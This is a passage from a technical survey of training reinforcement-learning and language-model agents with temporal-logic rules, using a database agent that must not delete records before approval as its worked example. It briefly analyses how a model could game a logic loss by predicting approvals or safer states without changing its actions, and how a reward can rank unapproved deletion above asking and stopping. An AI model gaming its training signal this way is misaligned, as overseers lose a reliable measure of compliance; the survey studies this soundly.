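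The approach in the last row solves a different problem. Aksaray and colleagues point out that Q-learning maximises a sum of rewards, while robustness is built from minima and maxima, so they use an approximation that Q-learning can handle. According to *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, this approximation uses log-sum-exp, whose sum over steps suits Q-learning. Smoothing is therefore useful here for a reason unrelated to derivatives. The rule "never X until Y" needs no approximation. If the reward at each step is the change in score, the rewards add up to exactly the final robustness, −0.03 here, provided that training doesn't discount later rewards.

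The changes differ from the running scores themselves, and Bozkurt and colleagues warn that training on a sum of these intermediate robustness scores can produce the wrong behaviour. Suppose one hand stays 1 m from the zone for 99 steps, then breaks the rule by going half a metre in without the part. Its scores add up to 98.5. A hand that stays 10 cm outside for all 100 steps keeps the rule, but its scores add up to only 10.

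### Which rules need the full history?

In an appendix, Bozkurt and colleagues go further and argue that STL robustness requires the whole trace, and that no compact memory can replace it as the automaton does for LTL. Their four-legged robot's state has 37 numbers per step, so including all 1,024 steps would expand it to almost 38,000.

For "never X until Y" this is wrong, as the two running numbers show. It is also wrong for other rules without time windows. Take the rule "every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation", with r_t as the margin of "refund" and c_t as the margin of "confirmation". One running number is enough:

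```
score_t = max( c_t, min( score_(t-1), -r_t ) )
```

A new confirmation can improve the result for every earlier refund at once, so the agent doesn't have to store the refunds separately. In general, a rule without time windows needs a fixed number of running values. That number depends on the formula and can be large for a complicated one, but it doesn't increase as the trace gets longer.

The claim applies more strongly to windows that move along the trace. Suppose a confirmation must follow each refund within 50 steps. A true-or-false monitor needs only a countdown for the oldest unconfirmed refund. Computing the robustness score may require storing about 50 values, because each recent refund can have a different margin and a different best confirmation so far. With a window of 1,000 steps, or several long nested windows, the memory needed can approach the size of the full history.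 A window that starts at the beginning of the run, such as "grip the part within the first 160 steps", needs only a running value and a clock.

### Robustness and reward monitors

In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016), Li, Vasile and Belta used robustness as the reward to train a Baxter robot to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The robot had to learn where to move and when to open its gripper. The team scaled the gripper's margins to match the others, so that no part of the formula dominated the minimum. The robot received its score only at the end of each trace, which gives little guidance in a long task.

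*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) instead computes a reward at every step. Its monitors evaluate LTLf formulas over truth values between 0 and 1, and store running values in registers. For "X until Y", the registers hold the lowest value of X so far, the highest value of Y so far, and the best value found for the whole formula. The register for Y is redundant because the lowest value of X can only fall, so combining it with an earlier Y never improves on the best value already stored. If an agent breaks a safety rule, the monitor can also block all reward for the rest of the run.

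They compared graded monitors with true-or-false monitors and hand-written rewards in 12 standard test environments. The measure was task completion at the end of each episode, averaged over the whole of training:

| Environment | Hand-written reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-link arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
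| Taxi (grid world) | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Island Navigation (grid world) | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Frozen Lake (grid world) | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The graded monitor did better than the true-or-false one in 11 environments, often by a small amount, but did worse in Frozen Lake. Adalat and Belardinelli note that in grid worlds a simple distance to the goal ignores obstacles, so a graded reward can lead the agent into dead ends. The comparison may be biased towards the graded monitor. In the cart-and-pole task, for example, the measure of completion is the average of the same two graded quantities used in that monitor's formulas.

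Their formal definition also has a gap, because it adds the monitor's state to what the agent observes but not the register values. In a graded monitor, the registers record whether Y has happened. An agent that must obey "never X until Y" would need them as inputs, unless the environment's state already shows this.

### Subgoals with fixed times

*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) splits an STL formula into subgoals to reach at specific times and constraints to satisfy over intervals. For example, "stay outside the zone until the arm has the part" becomes "have the part at step 40" and "stay outside the zone up to step 40". The step number is a variable. A sampler proposes values for it, and the policy receives the chosen value as an input. During training, the sampler mixes random times, times that the critic rates highly, and times that worked well in earlier runs.

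Once the time is fixed, a clock shows whether the prohibition still applies. The state also includes the number of subgoals reached and flags for broken constraints. The agent receives a reward for approaching the current subgoal, reaching it and finishing the task, and a penalty for breaking a constraint. The robustness score counts only at the end.

This approach fits strong until better than weak until, because weak until contains an "or", which the method doesn't cover. The agent must also be able to make Y happen at a planned time. The arm can do this with its grip, but the database agent can't control when an approval is given.

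The team tested ten formulas on each of five simulated systems, with seven training runs per formula. Most runs lasted 100 steps. Each competing method had ten attempts per starting state and kept the best one, while TGPO had only one. On a point robot moving in a plane, the full method succeeded in 87.5% of cases, only slightly more than the 84.1% for a method that stores a segment of the trace. On a quadrotor it reached 86.5%, and on a four-legged robot 61.6%, where most of the other methods stayed below 10%. (The baseline that differentiates the robustness score did well on a robot arm but failed completely on the four-legged robot, probably because the simulator's gradients were inaccurate.)

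Further tests on the point robot show which parts of the method matter:

| What the agent remembers | What it earns reward for | Success |
|---|---|---|
| clock and flags | final robustness | 11.7% |
| clock and flags | robustness, constraints | 46.9% |
| clock and flags | robustness, constraints, distance to subgoal | 84.6% |
| clock only | robustness, constraints, distance to subgoal | 47.5% |
| neither | robustness, constraints, distance to subgoal | 11.4% |

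A graded score at the end of the run was therefore not enough, even with adequate memory, and good rewards without memory were no better. The method also kept a high success rate on the point robot when Meng and colleagues extended simple formulas to 1,000 steps, while the success rates of the other reinforcement-learning methods dropped sharply. They tested formulas with at most five time variables, so it isn't clear how well the search for times works with more.

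### Gaits for a four-legged robot

A window of history works well for rules about patterns that recur over a short period. *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Atasever, Azbijari et al., 2026) uses STL rules for three gaits of a simulated Barkour robot. The robot should walk at low speeds, trot with diagonal legs moving together at medium speeds, and bound with its front legs and hind legs moving in pairs at high speeds. Other rules limit torque and tilt and keep the speed close to the command. The thresholds came from 50 expert runs per gait.

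At each step, PPO received a reward based on how well the last 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds, satisfied these rules. The reward combined the rules with a softmax-mean minimum, which is never below the exact minimum, so it could be positive while the robot slightly broke one of them. PPO doesn't differentiate the reward, so the smoothing only changed how much reward the robot got for partial compliance. The policy observed only 15 past steps, so part of the reward depended on events it could no longer observe.

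The robot used the intended gait at every speed tested. It stayed within 15% of the commanded speed in all runs up to 2.0 m/s and in 70% of runs at 2.1 m/s. With a standard hand-written reward, it also held 1.9 m/s in every run, but it did not change to a bound, and it failed at 2.0 m/s.

The window's length hardly affected the robot's speed but did affect its gait. With a one-step window, the robot held its speed in every run but didn't consistently use the intended gait. With windows of 10 steps or more, it used the intended gait consistently. But no single length was best for changing gaits. Changes from trot to bound succeeded in 50–90% of runs with a 10-step window, but in at most 35% with longer ones. Changes from bound to trot succeeded in at most 10% of runs with a 10-step window and at least 85% with a 20-step one. The team judged gaits by watching videos and tested only in simulation.

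A follow-up, *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026), used two language models, GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6, to write the structure of the formulas and again took the numbers from expert runs. The team discarded any formula whose median robustness on the expert data was negative. This filter is lenient because it keeps a rule even if the expert breaks it almost half the time.

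With Qwen's gait rules, the robot held every commanded speed up to 2.1 m/s but missed several of the slower gaits. With GPT's gait rules, it reproduced the slower gaits better but fell short of the commanded speed from 1.9 m/s upwards. When the prompt didn't ask for particular gaits, GPT's rules did better than Qwen's and worked at all speeds. But the robot then bounded even at 0.3 m/s, with its body bouncing up and down. This still counted as fully successful because the robot satisfied the speed rule and no rule described the gait.

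### Limits on violations

A temporal rule can also limit an agent that has a separate task reward. The simplest method is to subtract a fixed penalty, w, from the reward for each violation. The engineer has to choose w without knowing how much reward a violation can earn. If the database agent gains 5 points by deleting records before approval and w is 3, it learns to break the rule.

A Lagrange multiplier, λ, replaces w with a weight that changes during training. The engineer chooses a limit on the average cost, and after each round of training the software updates the weight:

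```
λ  becomes  max( 0, λ + α × (average cost − limit) )
```

*Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which limits the power that a vehicle uses, describes the multiplier as a state of the optimiser instead of a fixed setting. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it. The engineer therefore doesn't have to guess how heavily to weigh cost against reward. Doubling all task rewards doesn't make violations permanently worthwhile, because the multiplier can rise to offset the increase.

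This can go wrong, as an idealised example shows. Suppose the limit is 0.02 violations per run, α is 2, and the policy immediately switches to whichever behaviour gives the higher penalised reward. Breaking the rule still earns 5 points, so at first the agent breaks it in every run and λ rises by 1.96 per round. After three rounds λ is 5.88, and the agent starts to comply. λ then falls by 0.04 per round until it drops below 5, when the agent starts breaking the rule again. From then on, it breaks the rule in one round out of every 50, and in every run of that round. Violations average exactly 0.02 per run, as requested, but whether the final policy complies depends on when training stops.

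Real policies change more gradually, but oscillation is a known problem. *TCRL* (2026) reduces it by adjusting the multiplier with a PID controller, which also responds to how fast the cost is changing. *PPO-EAL* (2026) adds a fixed penalty on the square of the excess cost, which takes effect before the multiplier has grown.

Even when the method works perfectly, it only keeps an average below a limit. If each run that breaks the rule counts as 1, a limit of 0.02 permits 2 bad runs in 100, and the limit doesn't apply during training. Many versions also give later violations less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a violation at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. Even a limit of zero doesn't guarantee compliance, because λ rises only after violations happen and the policy still chooses its actions at random.

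*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines a multiplier with LTL automata. An automaton tracks each rule and gives a penalty when the agent breaks it. In the CARLA driving simulator, the agent also observes the automaton's state. The method adds little computation. In a simpler environment, training took 235 seconds instead of 226.

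In CARLA, the version with a strict limit had a collision rate of 0.143, compared with 0.262 for plain PPO. But each figure averages only three training runs, with standard deviations of about 0.11, so the difference could be due to chance. The strict version also exceeded its limit of 0.02, with a reported cost of 0.25. A version with a looser limit of 0.1 stayed within it, with a cost of 0.08, and completed 24% of its routes, compared with 1% for plain PPO.

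The other environment is closer to the worked example, because its rules include "avoid blue until green". The robot hit walls there in 4.3% and 4.7% of cases with the two LTL versions and 3.7% with plain PPO. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often their agents entered the blue zone too early, which is a different event from hitting a wall. They give a violation cost of 56.98 for a multiplier method without LTL, but no matching figure for their own.

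They also prove that training approaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point, where small changes to the policy or the multiplier bring little further improvement. This doesn't guarantee compliance. Their bound on the constraint error includes the largest amount by which any policy could exceed the limit. The error can never be larger than that anyway, so the theorem doesn't show that violations decrease.

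## Can gradients pass from a temporal rule into a model that generates tokens?

The policy gradient needs no derivative of the rule, but its estimates are noisy. An alternative is to pass gradients from the rule into the language model. At each step, the model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and these probabilities vary smoothly with the model's parameters. However, choosing an actual token from these probabilities obstructs the gradient.

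### Where the gradient stops

Suppose the database agent's model gives "delete" a probability of 0.30 and "ask for approval" a probability of 0.70. To choose between them, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "delete" if the number is below 0.30. If it draws 0.52, the agent asks for approval. With the same draw, raising the probability of "delete" to 0.31 doesn't change the choice, which flips only when that probability passes 0.52.

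The derivative of the choice is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The tool's reply, the later tokens and the verdict on the rule all depend on this choice, so no gradient from the verdict can pass back through it.

The chance of a violation changes smoothly with the model's probabilities because it averages over every number the software might draw. If deleting now would break the rule, raising the probability of "delete" from 0.30 to 0.31 raises the chance of a violation at this step by exactly 0.01. A training method can therefore differentiate this chance instead of the verdict on one trace.

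### The automaton as matrices

*DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) calculates this chance by writing the rule's automaton as a set of matrices, one for each symbol that can occur in a trace. Each matrix has a row for every current state and a column for every next state, with a 1 where the symbol leads from the row's state to the column's state and a 0 elsewhere.

The three-state automaton for "never X until Y" needs three matrices, one each for X, Y and "neither". If the model gives X a probability of x and Y a probability of y, the method weights the three matrices by the symbols' probabilities and adds them:

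```
                    to waiting    to released    to violated
from waiting        1 - x - y          y              x
from released           0              1              0
from violated           0              0              1
```

The run starts with all its probability on "waiting", written as the row vector (1, 0, 0). Multiplying this vector by the matrix for each step in turn gives the probability of each state after that step. At the end, the entry for "released" is the chance of satisfying strong until, and the sum of the entries for "released" and "waiting" is the chance of satisfying weak until. The calculation uses only additions and multiplications, so ordinary deep-learning software can differentiate it. The ones and zeros stay fixed during training, and the gradient passes through them to the network that supplied x and y.

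The method assumes that exactly one symbol occurs at each step, which is true of a log with one tool call per step. If several predicates can hold at once, every combination needs its own symbol, so ten independent predicates would need 1,024 symbols.

### A 50-step example

Suppose the chance of X is 0.01 and the chance of Y is 0.04 at every step, whatever happened before.

| After step | Waiting | Released | Violated |
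|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9025 | 0.078 | 0.0195 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.738 | 0.185 |

The last entry also has a simple formula. To break the rule at step t, a run needs t − 1 steps with neither event and then X, which has a probability of 0.95^(t−1) × 0.01. Adding these up over 50 steps gives:

```
0.01 × (1 − 0.95^50) / 0.05  =  0.2 × (1 − 0.95^50)  =  0.185
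```

The factor 0.2 is the chance that X comes first, given that one of the two events happens. The other factor is the chance that either event happens within 50 steps. A 1% risk per step therefore amounts to a risk of almost one in five over the whole run.

For general x and y over n steps, with s = x + y, the chance of a violation and its derivatives are:

```
V     = (x/s) × (1 − (1−s)^n)
dV/dx =  (y/s²) × (1 − (1−s)^n) + (x/s) × n × (1−s)^(n−1)  =  15.6
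dV/dy = −(x/s²) × (1 − (1−s)^n) + (x/s) × n × (1−s)^(n−1)  =  −2.9
```

Lowering x from 0.01 to 0.009 at every step therefore lowers the chance of a violation by about 0.016, to 0.169. The early steps matter most. The derivative with respect to x at the first step alone is 0.82, while for the last step alone it is 0.08, because most runs have left the "waiting" state by then.

Because the derivative for Y is negative, gradient descent would also raise the probability of an approval, even though someone other than the database agent makes that decision. If the model generates the whole log, including the approver's replies, it can lower its loss by predicting more approvals without becoming more careful about deletions. The training software should therefore treat approvals as given and block the gradient through y.

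### Why a language model needs sampled continuations

The example assumed that the probabilities at each step don't depend on earlier tokens, but language models are autoregressive, so theirs do. Suppose that half of all runs start on a hasty plan, with x at 0.02 and y at 0, and the other half on a careful one, with x at 0 and y at 0.08. The averages at every step are still 0.01 and 0.04, so the matrices would still give a violation probability of 0.185. But careful runs never break the rule, and hasty runs break it with a probability of 1 − 0.98^50, or 0.64, so the true probability is 0.32.

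To get the right answer, the software would have to add up the probabilities of all possible traces. With 52 symbols and 50 steps, there are about 10^86 of them. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, point out that no shortcut is likely to work in general. For autoregressive models, even the probability that a given symbol appears at a given position is #P-hard to compute, which puts it among counting problems with no known efficient solution.

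Their own method, an early attempt to get around this, samples one sequence from the model and considers only sequences near it. For each position, it calculates how likely every possible token would be with the rest of the sequence fixed. It then treats the positions as independent, so it can compute exactly the probability that the rule is satisfied under this simplified distribution. The procedure scores one variant for every token in the vocabulary at every position, which, if followed literally, means a million variants for a 20-token sentence and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

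Ahmed and colleagues used the loss to train GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, to avoid a list of offensive words. They measured how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic. The rate was 34.1% for the original model, 14.1% after fine-tuning on the model's own non-toxic text, and 9.8% when they added the logic loss to that fine-tuning. Blocking the listed words during generation, instead of adding the logic loss, lowered the fine-tuned model's rate to 10.7%. This suggests that training with the logic loss also reduced toxic text that contained none of the listed words. The experiment didn't test whether a model can learn an order of events, because the rule only had the form "never X".

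The later methods in this section that train sequence generators instead sample complete continuations from the model and average the results. The model generates each token based on the earlier ones, so the hasty and careful plans appear in the right proportions. But this brings back the sampling step that stopped the gradient.

### The Gumbel-softmax relaxation

A standard trick samples tokens using random noise that doesn't depend on the model's parameters. For each token i with probability p_i, the software draws a random number u_i between 0 and 1 and computes g_i = −ln(−ln u_i), called Gumbel noise. It then picks the token with the largest value of ln p_i + g_i, which selects each token with exactly its probability p_i. Choosing the largest value is now the only step without a useful derivative.

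Gumbel-softmax replaces that choice with a set of weights that add up to 1:

```
w_i = e^((ln p_i + g_i)/τ) / sum over k of e^((ln p_k + g_k)/τ)
```

The number τ is the temperature. As it approaches zero, the largest value gets a weight of 1 and all the others 0, which is an ordinary sample. At higher temperatures the result is a blend of tokens. Take the probabilities from the 50-step example and a draw with noise of 3.5 for X, 0.2 for Y and −0.3 for "neither":

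| | X | Y | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary sample | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weights at τ = 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Weights at τ = 1 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

The ordinary sample follows the rule at this step, but at a temperature of 1, the same draw moves 31% of the automaton's weight to "violated".

These errors don't cancel out over many draws. If an agent deletes with probability 0.01 and otherwise does something else, the average weight on deleting is 0.037 at a temperature of 1, about 0.02 at 0.7 and 0.015 at 0.5. The gradient is correct for the blended traces but biased for the real ones, and in this example the blended traces make rare violations look more common than they are. Lowering the temperature τ reduces the bias but makes the gradient noisier. The derivative of a token's weight w with respect to its log probability ln p is w(1 − w)/τ,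 which at a low temperature is close to zero in most draws and very large in the few where two tokens nearly tie.

### Local and global logic losses

*Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (Mezini, Umili and colleagues, 2025) combines Gumbel-softmax with the matrix automaton to train networks that predict how a business process will continue. Given the first steps of a travel request, for example, the network predicts the remaining steps one at a time until it produces an end marker. The training loss is a weighted sum of the usual prediction error and one of two logic losses.

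To compute the global logic loss, the network generates several whole continuations from the same starting steps, using Gumbel-softmax weights in place of single symbols. The automaton returns the probability that each continuation satisfies the rule, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability. Mezini and colleagues give an example with three traces and the rule that every a must be followed later by a b. With ordinary sampling, the traces would score 0, 1 and 0, because one never ends, one complies and one ends too early. With Gumbel-softmax weights, they score 0.17, 0.80 and 0.02, which gives an average of 0.33 and a loss of 1.11.

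This loss works for any LTLf rule, but the network has to generate complete continuations throughout training. It also has to take its own blended symbols as input, although its training data contain only single symbols. A low temperature keeps the blends close to single symbols.

The local logic loss needs no sampling. It follows a recorded trace from the training data, and at each step it adds up the probabilities of all next symbols that would lead to a state from which the rule can no longer succeed. The loss is the average of −ln(1 − that sum). For "never X until Y", the only such state during the run is "violated", so the forbidden probability is the chance of X while the automaton is waiting. Take a recorded run in which the database agent lists some records, asks for approval, receives it and deletes the records:

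| Recorded step | State before the step | Model's probability of deleting | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| list | waiting | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| ask | waiting | 0.05 | 0.051 |
| approval | waiting | 0.20 | 0.223 |
| delete | released | 0.90 | 0 |

The average is 0.071. The gradient lowers the chance of deleting at the first three steps and does not change it at the fourth. It shows the step where the model came closest to breaking the rule, whereas the global loss gives one result for the whole continuation.

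"Never X until Y" suits the local loss because a violation is irreparable as soon as it happens. An "eventually" rule can fail only when the trace ends, so for such a rule the local loss can only make the network less likely to produce the end marker too early. It doesn't penalise a network that keeps going forever without the required event. (The formula also breaks down on recorded traces that violate the rule. After the violation every next symbol leads to failure, and the loss becomes the logarithm of zero, so the software has to skip those steps or cap the loss.)

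The local loss is also limited because it trains the network only on histories from the data. When the network generates its own steps, it can reach situations that the data never covered. The global loss trains on the network's own output, which makes it noisier but closer to actual use.

### Results on three business processes

Mezini and colleagues tested both losses on records of sepsis treatment, IT problem reports and travel permits. Each training set had 547 to 1,665 traces. To make the task harder, they replaced up to 40% of the events in the training data with random ones. After this, only 35% of the IT traces and fewer than 5% of the sepsis and travel traces still obeyed all the rules. These are the results for a transformer at the highest noise level. Similarity measures how closely the predicted continuation matches the real one.

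| Process | Possible activities | Rules | Compliance: no logic loss / global / local | Similarity: no logic loss / global / local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 16 | 39 | 63.2% / 95.1% / 98.9% | 68.3% / 70.8% / 68.7% |
| IT problems | 7 | 7 | 91.6% / 100% / 98.6% | 91.5% / 86.4% / 92.9% |
| Travel permits | 51 | 56 | 85.4% / 98.1% / 99.6% | 85.1% / 85.9% / 85.8% |

Both losses taught the network to comply, even though most training examples in all three datasets broke the rules. Less noise left less room for improvement. When only 10% of events were random, the transformer without a logic loss already complied in more than 99% of cases on the IT and travel data.

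The global loss could also do harm if its weight was too high. For a smaller recurrent network on the sepsis data with 10% noise, giving the global loss 95% of the total weight produced perfect compliance, but similarity fell from 73.9% to 52.2%. With the local loss at the same weight, similarity fell only to 61.1%.

The test favours the method in one respect, because the team extracted the rules from the test traces. They kept the rules that at least 85% of the traces obeyed, then removed every trace that broke any of them. The rules were therefore correct for every test case, and training on them gave the networks some information about the test data. This matters more for the similarity figures than for compliance. The comparison also omits the simplest way to enforce a prohibition, which is to set the probability of X to zero during generation while the automaton is waiting. This filter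 guarantees compliance without any training, so a logic loss is worth using only if it adds something else, such as better continuations or good behaviour when the filter is absent.

Mezini and colleagues also tried to adapt STLnet, an older system that trains a network on STL rules. A "student" network proposes a continuation, a "teacher" corrects it until it satisfies the rule, and the student learns from the correction. The team translated their LTLf rules into STL, but STLnet ran out of memory while building its representation of the formula. They suspect the long time windows were the cause, since STL rules usually cover short intervals, whereas an LTLf operator covers the whole trace. The problem is in how STLnet handles formulas rather than in STL itself, since a single backward pass can score "never X until Y" on a trace of any length.

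### Transformer policies in a grid world

Ansarifard and colleagues applied the global loss to policies that choose actions in ColourBomb, a grid world where an agent has to reach a coloured goal without stepping on a bomb. The policies learned from a fixed set of recorded runs, with no further practice in the environment. One rule was "never step on a bomb", and the other also required the agent to reach a goal. Since reaching a goal ends the run, the second rule is equivalent to the strong until rule "no bomb until the goal".

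They tested two kinds of transformer. A Decision Transformer predicts actions that should lead to a chosen total reward, while a Trajectory Transformer predicts states, actions and rewards as one long sequence. The results for the second rule were very different:

| Policy | Weight of the logic loss | Satisfied the rule | Stepped on a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 0 | 0% | 100% |
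| Decision Transformer | 0.8 | 100% | 0% |
| Trajectory Transformer | 0 | 1.8% | 64.7% |
| Trajectory Transformer | 0.1 (the best value) | 4.7% | 65.0% |

The Decision Transformer improved suddenly as the weight increased. Weights of up to 0.4 had no effect. At 0.6 the agent avoided the bombs but never reached a goal. It did both only at 0.8, the highest weight tested. With three training runs per setting and no weights tested between these values, it isn't clear how reliably 0.8 works. The all-or-nothing rates also suggest that each trained policy followed much the same path every time.

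Ansarifard and colleagues don't explain the weak result for the Trajectory Transformer. One possible reason is the same problem as with the predicted approvals. The paper's rules apply to states, and a Trajectory Transformer predicts states as well as actions. It can therefore lower the logic loss by predicting that its usual actions will lead to safer squares, without changing where the agent actually goes.

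### Longer sequences without an automaton

The matrices become large when many rules apply at once. Combining k separate copies of the three-state rule into one automaton requires up to 3^k states, or 59,049 for ten copies. Running ten small automata side by side needs only 30 states, but multiplying their success probabilities gives the correct probability of satisfying all ten rules only if the rules succeed or fail independently.

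*Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the LTLf formula directly, without automata, using fuzzy operators, which combine degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The task is recognition rather than generation. A small image network learns to classify each picture in a sequence of digits or clothing, and its only feedback is whether the whole sequence satisfied a rule.

One of their rule templates, called Precedence, is exactly "never X until Y" in its weak form. The hardest test combined four Precedence rules over eight classes of digits, with sequences of up to 200 steps. At 200 steps, the results were:

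| Method | Pictures classified correctly | Sequences judged correctly | Time spent on the rule per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy, product operators | 95.6% | 94.7% | 1.6 s |
| Fuzzy, minimum and maximum | 14.9% | 52.6% | 0.5 s |
| Automaton, exact probabilities | 95.0% | 92.9% | 32.6 s |
| Automaton, fuzzy | 92.2% | 86.3% | 23.8 s |

The minimum and maximum failed almost completely, as expected of operators that send the whole gradient to a single step. The success of the product is more surprising, because its gradient usually decays on long traces. The structure of the data probably helped. The pictures were random, so for a rule about two single classes, X and Y, one of them first appears after about four steps on average, which settles the rule. A 200-step sequence therefore rarely tests whether the gradient can carry a condition across its full length. The experiment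 does show that direct evaluation is about 20 times faster than exact automata at this length, with no loss of accuracy.

One drawback of the fuzzy score is that it isn't a true probability. With product operators, the score for weak until depends on whether the software evaluates it directly or as "p until q, or always p". In one of the paper's examples, the two scores are 0.764 and 0.792.

### The distance to a language-model agent

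| Experiment | Network | Choices at each step | Sequence length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mezini and colleagues | recurrent network with under 150,000 parameters; transformer | 7 to 51 activities | 10 to 100 steps |
| Ansarifard and colleagues | two transformers, sizes not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Andreoni and colleagues | small image network | 2 to 8 classes in each of three streams | 2 to 200 steps |
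| Ahmed and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | about 50,000 tokens | short continuations of a prompt |

Only the last of these is a language model, and its rule had no temporal order. None of the networks called a software tool.

The size of the vocabulary is the easier problem. Mezini and colleagues include every symbol in the automaton. They say this may be impractical for a language model, and suggest merging all the symbols that the rule doesn't mention into one. The database agent's automaton would then need only three symbols. A deletion call usually takes several tokens, so the software would have to multiply their probabilities to get the probability of the call.

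Long sequences are harder to handle with the global loss. If an agent makes 50 tool calls and writes 200 tokens for each, every sampled continuation is 10,000 tokens long. The software has to generate these tokens one after another and store every token's intermediate results for the backward pass.

Tool calls are the most serious obstacle. Gumbel-softmax produces blends of tokens, and a database can't execute a call that is 70% "list records" and 30% "delete records". Even with an ordinary call, the database's reply has no derivative with respect to the tokens in the call. Training on the global loss would therefore require either a differentiable model of every tool or omitting the gradient through the replies.

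The local loss avoids these problems. It needs recorded runs, the automaton's state before each call, and the model's probability of making the forbidden call next. No tool has to run, and the recorded replies stay fixed, so the model can't lower the loss by predicting approvals. This makes it the most practical way to pass a gradient from a "never X until Y" rule into a language model. But none of these experiments tested it on a language model, and it would train the agent only on situations in the recorded runs.

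## Have language-model agents been trained on temporal rules, and with what results?

In 2026, Elkoussy and Perez used their AgentLTL framework to train a four-billion-parameter language model to put its tool calls in order, with a reward built from temporal rules. After training, the model followed multi-step procedures more closely and reached the right answer far more often. None of the logic losses above trained a language model to order its tool calls.

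The reward is a weighted count of true-or-false checks and contains no STL margin. Training uses a policy-gradient method, so it never differentiates the rule.

### From a trace of tool calls to a score

AgentLTL records each step of a run as a tool name, its arguments, its result and its position in the trace. The rule language has the usual LTL operators, including weak until. Unlike plain LTL, it also has predicates that can inspect arguments and results, and quantifiers that can range over values that appear during the run. For example, a rule can require that the agent later closes every file it opens.

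Simple ordering rules have ready-made predicates. *Before(ask, delete)* holds if the agent's first request for approval comes before its first deletion. This is stricter than either form of until because it is false unless both events happen, so an agent that asks, is refused and deletes nothing fails the check.

A rule written with weak until can also accept actions in the wrong order, because the paper defines the predicate *Called* over the whole trace instead of a single step. If approval arrives at any point in a finished run, "approval called" is already true at step one, so (not X) W Y accepts the run even if the agent deleted the records before getting approval. An engineer can avoid this by writing a custom predicate, which receives the current position as an input.

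For their experiments, Elkoussy and Perez didn't write the rules by hand. A program carries out each task correctly, and the software derives the checks from that reference trace, in six layers:

| Layer | What each check tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the agent took the right branch and avoided the wrong one | 2 |
| 2 | arguments that the prompt specifies | 1.5 |
| 3 | the whole sequence of calls is in order | 4 |
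| 4 | one particular call comes before another | 3 |
| 5 | the number of calls to a tool | 3 |
| 6 | all arguments, including values from earlier results | 1 |

The last layer has the lowest weight because one early arithmetic error makes every later argument wrong. The checks on order and number together carry about 73% of the total weight. The compliance score is then:

```
C = 1 − (weight of the violated checks) / (weight of all checks)
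```

Suppose the database agent should list some records, ask for approval, and delete the records after receiving it. If we leave out branches and arguments, one check covers the whole sequence (weight 4), two cover pairs of calls (weight 3 each), and three cover the number of calls (weight 3 each), so the total weight is 19.

| What the agent does | Weight violated | Score |
|---|---|---|
| list, ask, delete | 0 | 1 |
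| list, delete, ask | 7 | 0.63 |
| list, ask, stop | 10 | 0.47 |
| nothing | 19 | 0 |

An idle agent scores zero here, whereas it would satisfy (not X) W Y. But an agent that deletes without approval scores higher than one that asks and then stops. Deleting without approval fails two checks, on the sequence and on the pair "ask, delete", while asking and then stopping also fails the check on the count of deletions. Like any score built from true-or-false checks, this one also doesn't measure how serious a violation is.

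### How the training worked

The tasks used arithmetic tools with neutral names such as "tool_a". The model couldn't tell from these names what the tools computed, so it had to call them to find the answer. A prompt might require the model to call one tool, choose the next based on the result, and report a final number. The training set had 300 tasks built from 15 patterns, most with three to seven calls.

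The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several runs for the same prompt, 16 in this case, and makes the actions in above-average runs more likely. It needs no critic because it compares each run with the others in its group. Training adjusted only a small set of added weights and took about 317 hours on a single machine.

The reward had three parts:

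```
reward    = 0.5 × compliance + 0.25 × answer + 0.25 × closeness
answer    = 1 if correct, 0.1 if only the format is right, otherwise 0
closeness = e^(−d)
```

Here d is the edit distance to the reference trace. Each missing call, extra call or wrong tool adds 1, and the right tool with wrong arguments adds 0.5. A run with one wrong argument and one extra call therefore has a distance of 1.5 and a closeness of 0.22.

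In the database example, the agent that asks and stops scores 0.37 for closeness, and the agent that deletes first scores 0.14. That gap isn't quite enough to reverse their order, since before the answer counts, the agent that deletes first still earns 0.35 and the other earns 0.33.

Many small checks suit this training method better than a single pass-or-fail rule, because the model would learn nothing from a single rule whenever all 16 runs broke it. With a dozen or more checks, some runs usually break fewer than others.

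### The results

Elkoussy and Perez tested the model on new tasks of the same size and on a harder benchmark, with reference traces of up to 50 calls:

| Test | Tasks | Compliance before → after | Correct answers before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| training patterns, new values | 83 | 0.564 → 0.850 | 4.8% → 67.5% |
| the same, with optional extra calls | 100 | 0.619 → 0.769 | 12.0% → 46.0% |
| two unseen patterns | 39 | 0.628 → 0.803 | 7.7% → 46.2% |
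| new tool names | 39 | 0.647 → 0.772 | 23.1% → 61.5% |
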